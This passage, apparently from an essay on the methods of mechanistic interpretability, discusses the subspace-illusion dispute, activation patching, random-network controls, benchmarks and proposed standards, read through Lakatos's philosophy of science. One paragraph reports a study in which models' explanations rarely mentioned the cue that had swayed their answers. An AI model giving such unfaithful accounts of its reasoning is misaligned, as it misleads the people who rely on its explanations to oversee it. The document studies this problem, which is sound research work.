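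The match is only approximate, and it required a change to the patch. A direction of length one was too weak to reproduce ROME's edits, so Makelov and colleagues allowed v to have any length. Instead of copying a value from another input, they removed the activation's component along v, leaving x − (v · x)v. The two interventions were then very similar by all their measures in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL. When they removed u, the edit scores fell below 0.001. Conversely, for any one-dimensional patch there is a rank-1 edit that changes the MLP's output at the token concerned in exactly the same way. A permanent edit also acts on every other token, but in their tests this made almost no difference.

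This explains Hase and colleagues' result. To make a model output "Rome", an edit needs an MLP that can write the right direction into the residual stream and whose neurons respond differently to the Eiffel Tower than to other subjects. Almost any MLP can write that direction, and an MLP's neurons can respond differently wherever the residual stream contains information about the subject. Neither condition requires the MLP to have stored the Eiffel Tower's location, so edits should succeed in many layers whether or not the fact is stored there. This may also explain the exception, since no attention head remains after the last layer to carry a change from the subject's position to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

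For Makelov and colleagues, the illusion is to infer from an edit's success that the layer had stored the fact. They did not regard the edit itself as illusory, because an edit is supposed to change the model. They measured only how well the edits made the false answer more likely and how much they disturbed the layer's output, not whether related facts changed as they should. Their account therefore explains why it is easy to make a model repeat a new answer, but not where one would have to intervene to change what the model infers from the fact.

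### Whether an old anomaly counts as a new prediction

Hase and colleagues published their finding before Makelov and colleagues explained it. The finding can therefore count as a new prediction only under Zahar's amendment, and only if nobody devised the theory to account for it.

The paper's list of who did what gives some evidence on this point. Neel Nanda had the original idea of the illusion and devised the conceptual example, while Aleksandar Makelov found the connection with factual recall. This suggests that the theory began as an account of patching and that the result about editing was a by-product, as Mercury's orbit was for Einstein. But the list does not give the order of events, and the team may have known of Hase and colleagues' result from the start. The comparison with Einstein is also generous, because Makelov and colleagues had to adapt the patch before it would match ROME's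 edits. They chose the disconnected part of their direction to produce the match, so it is less surprising that removing this part destroyed the effect.

The same theory also predicted things that nobody had observed, so the explanation does not depend entirely on the amendment. It implied that a random MLP in the right place would do as well as a trained one, that the two parts of the direction would be about equally long, and that the effect would be strongest where the signal passes by. Experiments confirmed all three predictions, though the team that proposed the theory also ran the tests. Hase and colleagues' hypothesis mostly restated what they had found and did not explain how a layer without the fact could produce it.

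The account is also tied more closely to the programme's ideas than the criteria for circuits were. Someone who rejected features could accept the formula for a patch, which is plain linear algebra, but the argument that illusory directions should be common assumes that a feature has a direction in the residual stream and that a few components pass it on while the rest do not take part. These assumptions are versions of the two claims in the proposed hard core. The assumption that failed, that a network uses any direction along which a patch works, belonged to the protective belt, and the core helped to explain why it failed. On Lakatos's third sense of "ad hoc", the account does better than most of the tests for circuits did.

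That judgment assumes that the MLP direction is illusory, which researchers at Stanford disputed in a reply. Atticus Geiger, who had led the work on DAS, pressed the team on how it framed the result and became a co-author of the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The dispute has less bearing on the explanation of Hase and colleagues' result, because an edit can succeed in a layer that had not stored the fact, whether or not one calls the direction an illusion.

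## 2024–2026: The dispute over the subspace illusion and what followed from it

### An illusion or a fact about geometry

In January 2024, two months after Makelov and colleagues published, the group behind DAS responded with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They accepted most of the measurements but rejected the word "illusion". The exchange was friendly, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda commented on a draft of the reply. Makelov and colleagues had already responded to several of the objections in their original paper.

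The main objection is that even a direction that faithfully carries a feature will usually have a part that later weights ignore. A network's activations vary over some region of activation space as its inputs vary, and this region need not be at right angles to the directions that later weights ignore. Wu and colleagues therefore agreed that Makelov and colleagues' effect would be common in MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. They called it "a simple fact about the geometry of representations", and said that a well-supported case would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

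Both sides thus expected the same experimental results. They disagreed about whether a layer represents the order of the names if replacing the layer's whole activation does not make the model switch names. Makelov and colleagues thought not, mainly because a layer with random weights gave the same result. The reply does not discuss that experiment. But Makelov and colleagues conceded that calling the direction illusory depends on treating attention heads, MLP layers and the residual stream as real boundaries, and is "much more tenuous" if one may freely mix activations across them. They expected explanations that mix heads and MLP layers to be less simple and less principled. That is a reasonable view of what makes an explanation good, but a patching experiment can't confirm it.

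### Whether 4.2% counts as a finding

The second objection was that Makelov and colleagues had found nothing in the MLP layer. Wu and colleagues judge a direction by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network's output matches that of the hypothesised algorithm. In earlier work on the language model Alpaca, they had reached about 85%. The MLP direction reached 4.2%, so a researcher who used DAS as its developers intended would have discarded it.

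They also criticised the measure that Makelov and colleagues preferred, the fraction of the logit difference that a patch removes. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the wrong one 0.495. A patch that lowers the right name's probability to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. But GPT-2 small's preference was much stronger than in this example. Its logit difference averaged about 3.3 on these prompts, or odds of about 27 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of that logit difference lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues pointed out that three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

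Wu and colleagues then repeated the experiment and extended it to other parts of the network. They trained each direction on 200 pairs of prompts and tested it on a sentence template they had not used in training.

| Where they trained the direction | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| Residual stream just before layer 8 | About 11% |
| Output of layer 8's attention heads together | About 48% |
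| Residual stream just after layer 8 | About 70% |
| Neuron activations in layer 8's MLP | 4% |
| Input or output of the MLP, in any layer | 0% |
| Any single attention head in layer 8 | 0% |
| Heads 6 and 10 of layer 8 together | Under 20% |

The figures for the residual stream after layer 8 and for the MLP's neurons are close to Makelov and colleagues' 74.8% and 4.2%. The replication also supports the older account of the circuit, because the signal enters the residual stream mainly through layer 8's attention. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered the accuracy most, and Wang and colleagues had already identified both as S-inhibition heads.

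However, the results for single heads weaken the objection. Head 6 scored 0% on its own, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the signal is distributed over many heads. They had taken 4.2% in the MLP as a failure to find any relevant structure, and by that standard they had also found none in head 6. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a component supplies part of a signal or none of it, so other evidence is needed.

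Wu and colleagues' third objection concerned the experiments on facts. The patches there often did change the answer, but Makelov and colleagues had tested each direction on the same pair of facts they had trained it on. Wu and colleagues argued that such a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, which they considered an uninteresting algorithm, and that it would probably not work on other facts. Makelov and colleagues used 40 pairs of facts covering eight relations, so the result does not depend on one pair. The criticism is still fair if the question is whether a careful user of DAS would be misled. It matters less to the explanation of why edits succeed in so many layers, because those edits also change one fact at a time.

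Makelov and colleagues avoided this flaw in the naming task by testing their directions on new prompts. When they deliberately trained directions on only two names, the directions did much better on those names than on others. But even then the effect stayed small in layers far from the signal.

Wu and colleagues also warned against inferring causes from how activations are distributed, citing Huang and colleagues' finding that neurons whose activity correlates with a concept may have little effect on the output. This is good advice, but Makelov and colleagues had also run interventions, and a disconnected direction itself correlates with a concept without affecting the output.

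### A counterexample to the test

The most precise objection concerned Makelov and colleagues' test for illusions. They removed the disconnected part of a direction and patched along the remainder to see whether the effect survived. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the toy network from the original paper, whose hidden state is (x, 0, x) and whose output is the dot product of that state with (0, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues had treated the third unit, (0, 0, 1), as the faithful direction, and its remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8, whereas the full patch gives 5. The remainder keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject the faithful direction.

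Neither paper gives the same calculation for the illusory direction, which is needed to interpret this result. The remainder of (1, 1, 0)/√2 is about (0, 0.57, 0.28), and patching along it gives 2.6, or 40% of the effect. The faithful direction therefore looks more suspicious than the illusory one under this form of the test.

But the formula for a patch requires a direction of length one, and both remainders are shorter. If r is a remainder and Δ is the difference between the two hidden states, patching along r without rescaling adds (r · Δ) r, whereas a proper patch adds (r · Δ) r / |r|². The unscaled patch is therefore |r|² times the size of the proper one, or 0.2 times for the faithful direction and 0.4 times for the illusory one. The failure to rescale accounts for the entire loss in both cases.

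| Direction | Remainder | Output without rescaling | Output with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.40, 0.20) | 1.8 | 5 |
| Illusory, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 0.57, 0.28) | 2.6 | 5 |

In a footnote, Wu and colleagues acknowledged that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the parts, but said that this makes the apparent illusion even larger. Yet they defined the illusion effect as the output after patching along the whole direction minus the output after patching along the remainder, and with rescaling this is 5 − 5 = 0. The effect is larger only if one puts the rescaled vectors into their simplified formula, which wrongly assumes that the rescaled parts still add up to the original direction. The formula would then give an illusion effect of 8, which implies an output of −3 after patching along the remainder, when the actual output is 5.

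After the recalculation, the third unit passes the test, but so does the illusory direction, so the test does not distinguish them. This will happen in any network with a single output, because the output depends on the hidden state through only one direction, here (0, 2, 1). Every remainder lies along that direction, so after rescaling they are all the same apart from their sign, and patching along any of them transfers the whole output. The test can only be informative if later weights read many directions, including some along which activations hardly vary on the task.

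GPT-2 small's MLP layers meet this condition because their weights read 768 dimensions. If the code did rescale, as described in the footnote, length cannot explain why the effect there fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The objection is stronger against the comparison with ROME, where directions could have any length and Makelov and colleagues patched along the remainder without rescaling it. The remainder's length may therefore have affected that result.

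Wu and colleagues drew a different lesson from the toy network. Like Makelov and colleagues, they rotated its axes so that one lies along the illusory direction, but left the third unit in place. The network then computes x − x + x. One can equally well say that the first two terms cancel and the last carries the input, or that the last two cancel and the first carries it.

### How each side handled the counterexample

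This exchange fits Lakatos's list of responses to counterexamples well, though this classification is a reconstruction. The MLP direction is the proposed counterexample to the claim that a network uses any direction along which a patch works.

Describing the MLP direction as latent causal structure is monster-adjustment. It keeps the direction in the class of genuine representations and preserves the claim by widening "use" to cover pathways that have no net effect in ordinary runs. Lakatos's defender did something similar when he counted the faces of a star-shaped solid as triangles. Under this wider meaning, a layer with random weights may also have to count as containing latent causal structure.

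Saying that 4.2% is no finding is closer to monster-barring, because it denies that the patch worked at all. But Lakatos objected to narrowing a definition after an awkward case appears, and the Stanford group had been using interchange intervention accuracy for years. Their demand for separate training and test data was also already a standard rule in machine learning.

On the other side, Makelov and colleagues' advice to search in the residual stream is exception-barring, because it restricts the method to places where it seems safe. Their test is closer to lemma-incorporation. The derivation had exposed a hidden assumption that the part of a direction that varies with the input is also the part that affects the output, and the test turns this assumption into a condition. Wu and colleagues then looked for a counterexample to the condition, as Lakatos's students would have done. Their example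 fails to refute it, but leads to a further condition, which neither side had stated, that the later weights must read more than one direction.

### Whether the residual stream is safe

At least one later paper explicitly followed the advice. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites the illusion and gives its own use of the residual stream as one reason to trust its patches. The other main reason is that its method divides activation space into subspaces that are as independent of one another as possible, rather than choosing them for their effect on the output. An illusory direction would be a poor choice by that criterion, because activity along it depends strongly on activity in the rest of the space.

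Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, provide the most extensive evidence on how often learned directions mislead. They started from a puzzle in published results. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods of this kind, directions found by DAS typically score two to three times as high as a patch of the whole state, even though the whole state contains those directions.

Their explanation generalises the arithmetic of the illusion. Let w be the gradient of the output score with respect to the activations, and let Δ be the difference between the activations on the two inputs. For small changes, patching the whole state changes the score by w · Δ, and patching along a unit direction d changes it by (w · d)(d · Δ). The effects of patching along each of a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger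 effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

For a single pair of inputs, the best direction lies halfway between w and Δ, and its effect is

½ (w · Δ + |w| |Δ|)

If patching the whole state has no effect, w and Δ are at right angles, and the best direction is at 45 degrees to each. This is Makelov and colleagues' illusion, with Δ as the disconnected direction and w as the dormant one. In their GPT-2 small measurements, patching the whole MLP had an effect of −8%, and patching the learned direction had an effect of 46.7%. By the same reasoning, the rest of the activation must have an effect of roughly −55%, if the small-change approximation holds. We cannot tell from the sum whether to call this a dormant pathway or two signals that cancel.

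Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to the training objective. DAS usually uses cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a direction for making the desired answer more likely, even after patching it has as much effect as replacing the whole input. In one test on film reviews, patching a direction just before the output of the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, the learned directions came close to that effect in all fourteen models they studied.

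They also found that interchange intervention accuracy, the measure Wu and colleagues favoured, can hide the excess. It counts only whether the answer changes, so if patching the whole state already changes the answer, a direction that overshoots scores no higher. For the same reason, the measure is insensitive to small contributions.

These results bear only indirectly on Makelov and colleagues' prediction that nearly every unused MLP layer between two communicating components contains an illusory direction, because Tanyel and Ayvaz worked in the residual stream, not on MLP neurons. That makes their results more of a problem for the advice to search in the residual stream. Patching along directions trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than patching the whole state in most places inside the network, including places where patching the whole state had no significant effect. This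 happened mostly because the learned directions changed which positions later attention heads read from.

The residual stream at one token position is a bottleneck only for information that stays at that position. Later attention heads also read the other positions, so a patch at one of them can open a route that the network was not using. Even where nothing can bypass the patch, patching a single direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole stream. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues presented as a success had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. The excess should not count in the direction's favour, though it doesn't make the direction wrong, and they had other evidence for it. They had claimed only that the residual stream was less prone to illusions, and had recommended further checks.

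This explanation is progressive by Lakatos's standards because it covers an old anomaly as a special case and can predict, before anyone trains a direction, the largest effect that direction can have. But it is a result about vectors and training objectives, so someone who did not believe in features or circuits could accept all of it.

### States that a network never reaches

The other generalisation starts from the activations that patching produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and three colleagues at Stanford asked how often interventions produce activations that the network would not produce by itself. One of the four, Christopher Potts, had also co-written the reply to Makelov and colleagues.

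A simple case shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose all natural activations for some class of inputs lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and therefore outside the circle. Grant and colleagues showed that combining coordinates in this way will eventually produce points outside the natural region unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also measured the divergence for three common methods, including a version of DAS. In every case, the patched activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ among themselves.

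This contradicts a remark in the reply, where Wu and colleagues wrote that interchange interventions stay "by construction" within the region that inputs can produce. The toy network is already a counterexample. Its natural states all have the form (x, 0, x), but patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), and patching the illusory direction gives (3, 2, 1).

A patch can leave the natural region without being misleading. In the toy network, the faithful patch ends up about 2.83 from the nearest natural state and the illusory one about 2.45, so judging by distance alone would favour the illusory patch. Grant and colleagues distinguished harmless divergence, which later computation ignores, from pernicious divergence, which activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways that the test does not reveal. They applied this framework to Makelov and colleagues' case because any movement along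 a dormant direction is a divergence. They also stressed that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A change that does not affect a layer's output can still mislead someone who wants to know what each neuron contributed.

Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence between the two without reducing accuracy. A modified penalty also helped learned interventions work on unfamiliar cases in synthetic tasks. Grant and colleagues presented this as a first step. They showed that divergence is common in real models, but their examples of pernicious divergence were synthetic, so it remains unclear how many published explanations are wrong because of it.

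Other researchers have turned the idea into routine checks, with mixed results. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, describes a check that flags a patched activation if it is more than 2 units from the average on a scale that allows for normal variation. If the patch also has at least 10% of the original effect, the software classifies the divergence as pernicious. Both steps are questionable. With 100 dimensions and normally distributed activations, ordinary values lie about 10 units from the average, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything unless the software adjusts for the number of dimensions. One would also expect a large effect from a patch in the right place. The library's documentation credits Grant and colleagues with finding that a non-trivial fraction of large effects are spurious, which is a stronger claim than their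 synthetic examples establish.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how models arrive at the confidence they state, compares its patched activations with natural ones in Google's Gemma 3. The patched activations' lengths stayed within the natural range, and their directions barely changed. But natural activations in this model already point in almost the same direction, so the comparison might not reveal an unusual value along one direction. A second check is more persuasive. Patches at two neighbouring tokens disturbed the activations about equally, but one restored 24.3% of the model's confidence and the other restored none, a difference that general disruption would not explain.

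The most radical response is to train the model differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual methods explain models that were not trained to make the explanations valid. In its view, an explanation of which inputs or concepts produced an output is faithful only if training prepared the model for the altered states that the explanation relies on. The paper's 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in hidden tokens, so hiding a word to test whether it mattered puts the model in a kind of state that it met constantly in training. The model also passes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts. Its developers at the company Guide Labs report that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

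This requirement deals with the cause that Grant and colleagues identified, and it gives a reason for treating some interventions as valid and others as invalid. But meeting it means building a different kind of network. Olah and colleagues had claimed that people can find understandable features in networks that nobody designed to have them. If an intervention is valid only when training has prepared the model for it, many of the patches and ablations behind the published evidence for that claim would be invalid.

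## 2024–2026: Controls, statistical tests and benchmarks with known answers

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Most researchers study already-trained networks, so they cannot adapt the training to their methods, but they can test a method on a network where they know what the method should find. For example, a network with random weights has learned nothing, so even a convincing explanation of it cannot describe anything it learned. Makelov and colleagues used this reasoning when they tested patches on a random MLP.

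The control became well known through work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that an explanation should depend on a network's weights, because the weights hold everything the network has learned. For a network that computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the output's sensitivities to the two inputs are w₁ and w₂, so changing the weights changes the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of trained classifiers, either throughout the network or in one layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not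 depend on the weights or the training data, although both methods had done well on the usual measures.

Whether a method passes the random-network control depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, because it highlighted the right object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones. The images likely matter because a method that only traces edges will highlight the object in any picture that contains just one. A method that fails the control therefore cannot tell the trained network from the random one on the data tested, but it may do so on other data.

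### Sparse autoencoders and random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They first released the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title moves the criticism from the autoencoders to the metrics.

They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each model:

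- the model as it was before training
- the model with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either with or without its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input)
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that no token looked the same twice

A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per autoencoder, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in other passages had activated the latent. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the version given noise scored near chance. In the smaller models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that a similar score separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Another team had found a clear difference between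 networks trained on chess games and random ones. Heap and colleagues suggested that language is unusual because its meaningful concepts tend to be rare, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be.

The theory of superposition helps to explain why random networks pass. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few directions from a large set, so that x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

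Wx = (WD)z

which is again a sum of a few directions, with WD in place of D. An autoencoder can therefore find sparse structure in the output that was already in the input. In toy experiments, random MLPs also seemed to make some inputs sparser than before. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect mattered more in transformers.

They did find that trained and random networks differed in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it stayed low, because latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. But the spread was also high in the networks that received noise, so a high value does not by itself show that a latent represents something abstract.

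In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. One baseline froze the latents' directions dᵢ at their random starting values. Another did the same to the vectors wᵢ that determine what activates each latent. A third let each direction move during training but required it to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. They tested these baselines mainly on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

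| Measure | Baselines with random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding latents that match a given concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The scores are close, but the third baseline is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The other two baselines also learn half of the autoencoder in the usual way. The experiment therefore shows that these scores can't be used to certify a full set of learned features, which was Korznikov and colleagues' main conclusion, but it doesn't show that the fully trained latents are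 arbitrary.

### Explanations as estimates

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with a procedure that was standard at the time. Parts of its brain appeared to respond. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate and test it against a null model, a version of the network without the mechanism in question. Researchers apply the same method to the real network and to B null models, usually with randomised weights. If k of the null models score at least as well as the real network, then

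p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even this small number is enough to reach the conventional 5% threshold.

The paper applies this test to linear probes, with 100 random networks for each task:

| What the probe had to predict | Model | Result against guessing | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | All layers much better | No layer significantly better |
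| Each word's part of speech | BERT | All layers better | Only the middle layers better |
| The coordinates of a named place | Pythia-160m | Even the input embeddings much better | Better by the final layers |

BERT could still contain information about sentiment, despite the result in the first row. A random network gives each word a consistent vector, so a probe can detect words such as "awful" even though the network was never trained. The comparison with random networks therefore measures only what training added, leaving out information already in the text that the comparison with guessing counts.

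The paper describes this test as a low bar, because an explanation can beat every random network and still have rivals that fit equally well. Its example is a tiny system in which two parts, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either part is 1. Each part alone is enough to produce the right output, so there are several perfectly faithful circuits. One can separate them by forcing a part to 1 when X is 0, which makes the real system output 1:

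| Proposed circuit | Right in ordinary runs | Right when A is forced to 1 | Right when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | Yes | No |
| B only | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No |

Choosing the smallest faithful circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. Wang and colleagues had used a similar case to justify completeness. The paper generalizes the point by treating an explanation as identifiable only if the chosen tests leave one best candidate. This also explains the Hydra effect as a case of several sufficient pathways. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

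Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much the circuits researchers find depend on the sample of prompts and the settings. Many automated methods score each connection by the effect of patching it, average the scores over a set of prompts and keep the connections with the highest averages. Méloux and colleagues repeated this procedure on 100 resampled versions of a dataset, on reworded prompts and with different settings. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, on the naming task, the later-year task and a verb-agreement task.

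They compared circuits by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each that share 60 would score 60/140, or about 0.43. The circuits differed greatly under nearly every kind of change. The scores of individual connections also varied widely from prompt to prompt, even when the researchers calculated them exactly on the naming task, and faster approximations added more noise.

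Variation between prompts is not necessarily an error. If a connection's effect averages 1 with a standard deviation of 2, the average over 400 prompts still has a standard error of only 2/√400 = 0.1. But when many connections have similar averages, small errors can determine which ones are included in the circuit. Some of the other differences may also reflect different questions, since Miller and colleagues had argued that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. That explanation doesn't apply to resampled data, where the question stays the same. Anyone who publishes a circuit found this way should therefore report how much it changes under resampling, as Méloux and colleagues recommend.

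### Networks with a planted answer

Researchers can apply a method to a random network to see what results it produces when there is no mechanism to find. To test whether the method finds a mechanism that does exist, they need a network whose mechanism they already know.

Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, compiles such networks from short programs in RASP, a language whose basic operations match what attention heads and MLP layers can do. It converts each program into transformer weights and gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. ACDC perfectly recovered the circuits of tiny transformers compiled by Tracr once Miller and colleagues had matched the ablations.

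Compiled networks are much simpler than trained ones, with no backup heads and no superposition unless someone adds it. Makelov and colleagues' illusion requires an MLP that can write to directions it normally doesn't use, but a compiled MLP can write only what its program specifies. A method could therefore score perfectly on Tracr's networks without being tested on any of the problems that misled researchers elsewhere.

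InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, is a set of networks trained to contain chosen circuits. During training, the researchers swap the activations of the parts assigned to one step of an algorithm, and penalise the network if its output differs from the algorithm's output after the same swap. They also swap activations outside the circuit and penalise any effect on the output. Networks trained this way have weights that look more like those of ordinary networks. ACDC did well on them, and the best of the faster, gradient-based methods came close. But the second penalty removes the spare pathways that made real circuits hard to test. The planted circuit is also a reliable answer only if the swaps used to create it are reliable.

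The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, mostly uses ordinary language models. It covers four tasks, including indirect object identification and arithmetic, and five models, one of them from InterpBench. One part tests methods for finding circuits by measuring how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. The other uses interchange interventions to test methods for locating a variable, such as the carried digit in a sum. The best methods for finding circuits were attribution patching, which estimates the effects of patches from gradients, and methods that learn which connections to keep. DAS did best at locating variables, while sparse autoencoder latents did no better than neurons.

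No one knows the true mechanism of most of these models, so a high score shows only that a method does well on an agreed test. DAS also has an advantage in the second part, because it trains on labelled examples with an objective close to the one the benchmark uses for scoring. Tanyel and Ayvaz later showed that this kind of score can hide directions whose effect is too large. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that published circuits typically account for 60–80% of the variation in behaviour and that networks often rely on several redundant pathways, conditions that the planted mechanisms leave out.

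Tests with planted features rather than planted circuits have also given surprising results. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. These activations fitted the theory behind sparse autoencoders exactly, and the autoencoders had the right number of latents. When all features were equally common, a design called TopK, which allows a fixed number of latents to be active on each input, recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variation. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, mostly the most common features. Earlier experiments with planted features usually gave better results, but they used far fewer features per dimension. A method's performance can therefore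 depend on details of the planted answer that nobody can check in a real model.

### Proposals for common standards

In 2026 several groups tried to turn these separate checks into general standards. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, asked that claims about a model's internals be falsifiable (a test could prove them wrong), reproducible (they hold across runs and kinds of data) and predictive (they identify failures in advance). They rated four families of methods:

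| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base answers on concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Reading attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Lee and colleagues gave no scoring procedure, so the table records their judgment of the literature. The table also leaves out circuits and activation patching. The low rating of sparse autoencoders for reproducibility has some support, because the latents depend on the text used to train them. In one case, researchers used chat-formatted text to find a latent for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. The demand for predictions comes closest to Lakatos's view, but Lee and colleagues wanted predictions about where a model will fail, while he wanted predictions that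 test a theory.

Barez and colleagues proposed to evaluate every method on five questions:

- Do its importance scores match the effects of interventions?
- How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover?
- Do the findings survive new random seeds, settings and wordings?
- Are the parts it identifies necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour?
- Does the explanation help people to predict or repair the model?

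They gave formulas for each of the five and asked researchers to report them all, including unfavourable results. They acknowledged that other formulas are also reasonable, that thresholds may be arbitrary and that the full procedure may require too many resources for large studies.

Their suggested baselines include random directions in activation space, which would not have caught the subspace illusion. DAS found the illusory direction by searching for it, so that direction would easily have beaten a random one. The fair comparison was to run the same search on a random MLP.

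Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, found the same weakness when testing whether models use the cause of their answers when explaining them. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, but in three of the four models tested, the explanations mentioned the cue in at most 1.8% of cases.

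Eftekharizadeh then looked for a representation of the cue that affected the explanation. In the strongest case, a direction predicted the cue almost perfectly (R² = 0.95), and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so a comparison with the random direction alone would have greatly overstated the result.

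Popper wanted scientists to state in advance what would count against their theories, and Eftekharizadeh tried to do so. He built each estimator on one part of the data, chose the remaining details on a second part, and analysed a third part only once, after fixing the controls and decision rules. He would treat a failure only as "not established", because the cue might act through a route he had not tested. In a fourth model, one measure passed. He kept the result and the criterion, but reported that the intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts, so the result might not reflect the cue.

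### Whether such controls are ad hoc

Researchers can use all of these controls without believing in features or circuits. The random-network test that Heap and colleagues applied to transformers comes from work on saliency maps, and resampling comes from statistics. The controls have exposed failures that nobody had predicted, but there is a case for calling them ad hoc in Lakatos's third sense, because they don't follow from the programme's plan. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes many earlier fixes as statistical remedies "introduced case by case". It offers a common diagnosis for them based on statistics and the theory of causation rather than on an account of how networks represent things.

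One can reply that "ad hoc" is a criticism of changes that protect a theory, whereas a control could show that a result is wrong. There is a precedent in astronomy. In 1796 the British Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed an assistant whose timings of stars crossing a wire in the telescope lagged behind his own. In the 1820s Friedrich Bessel found that even skilled astronomers differed consistently from one another, and observatories began to correct for it. The correction had nothing to do with gravitation, but it would be odd to count it against Newton's programme. It concerned observation, and it made small deviations in the positions of stars and planets easier to trust.

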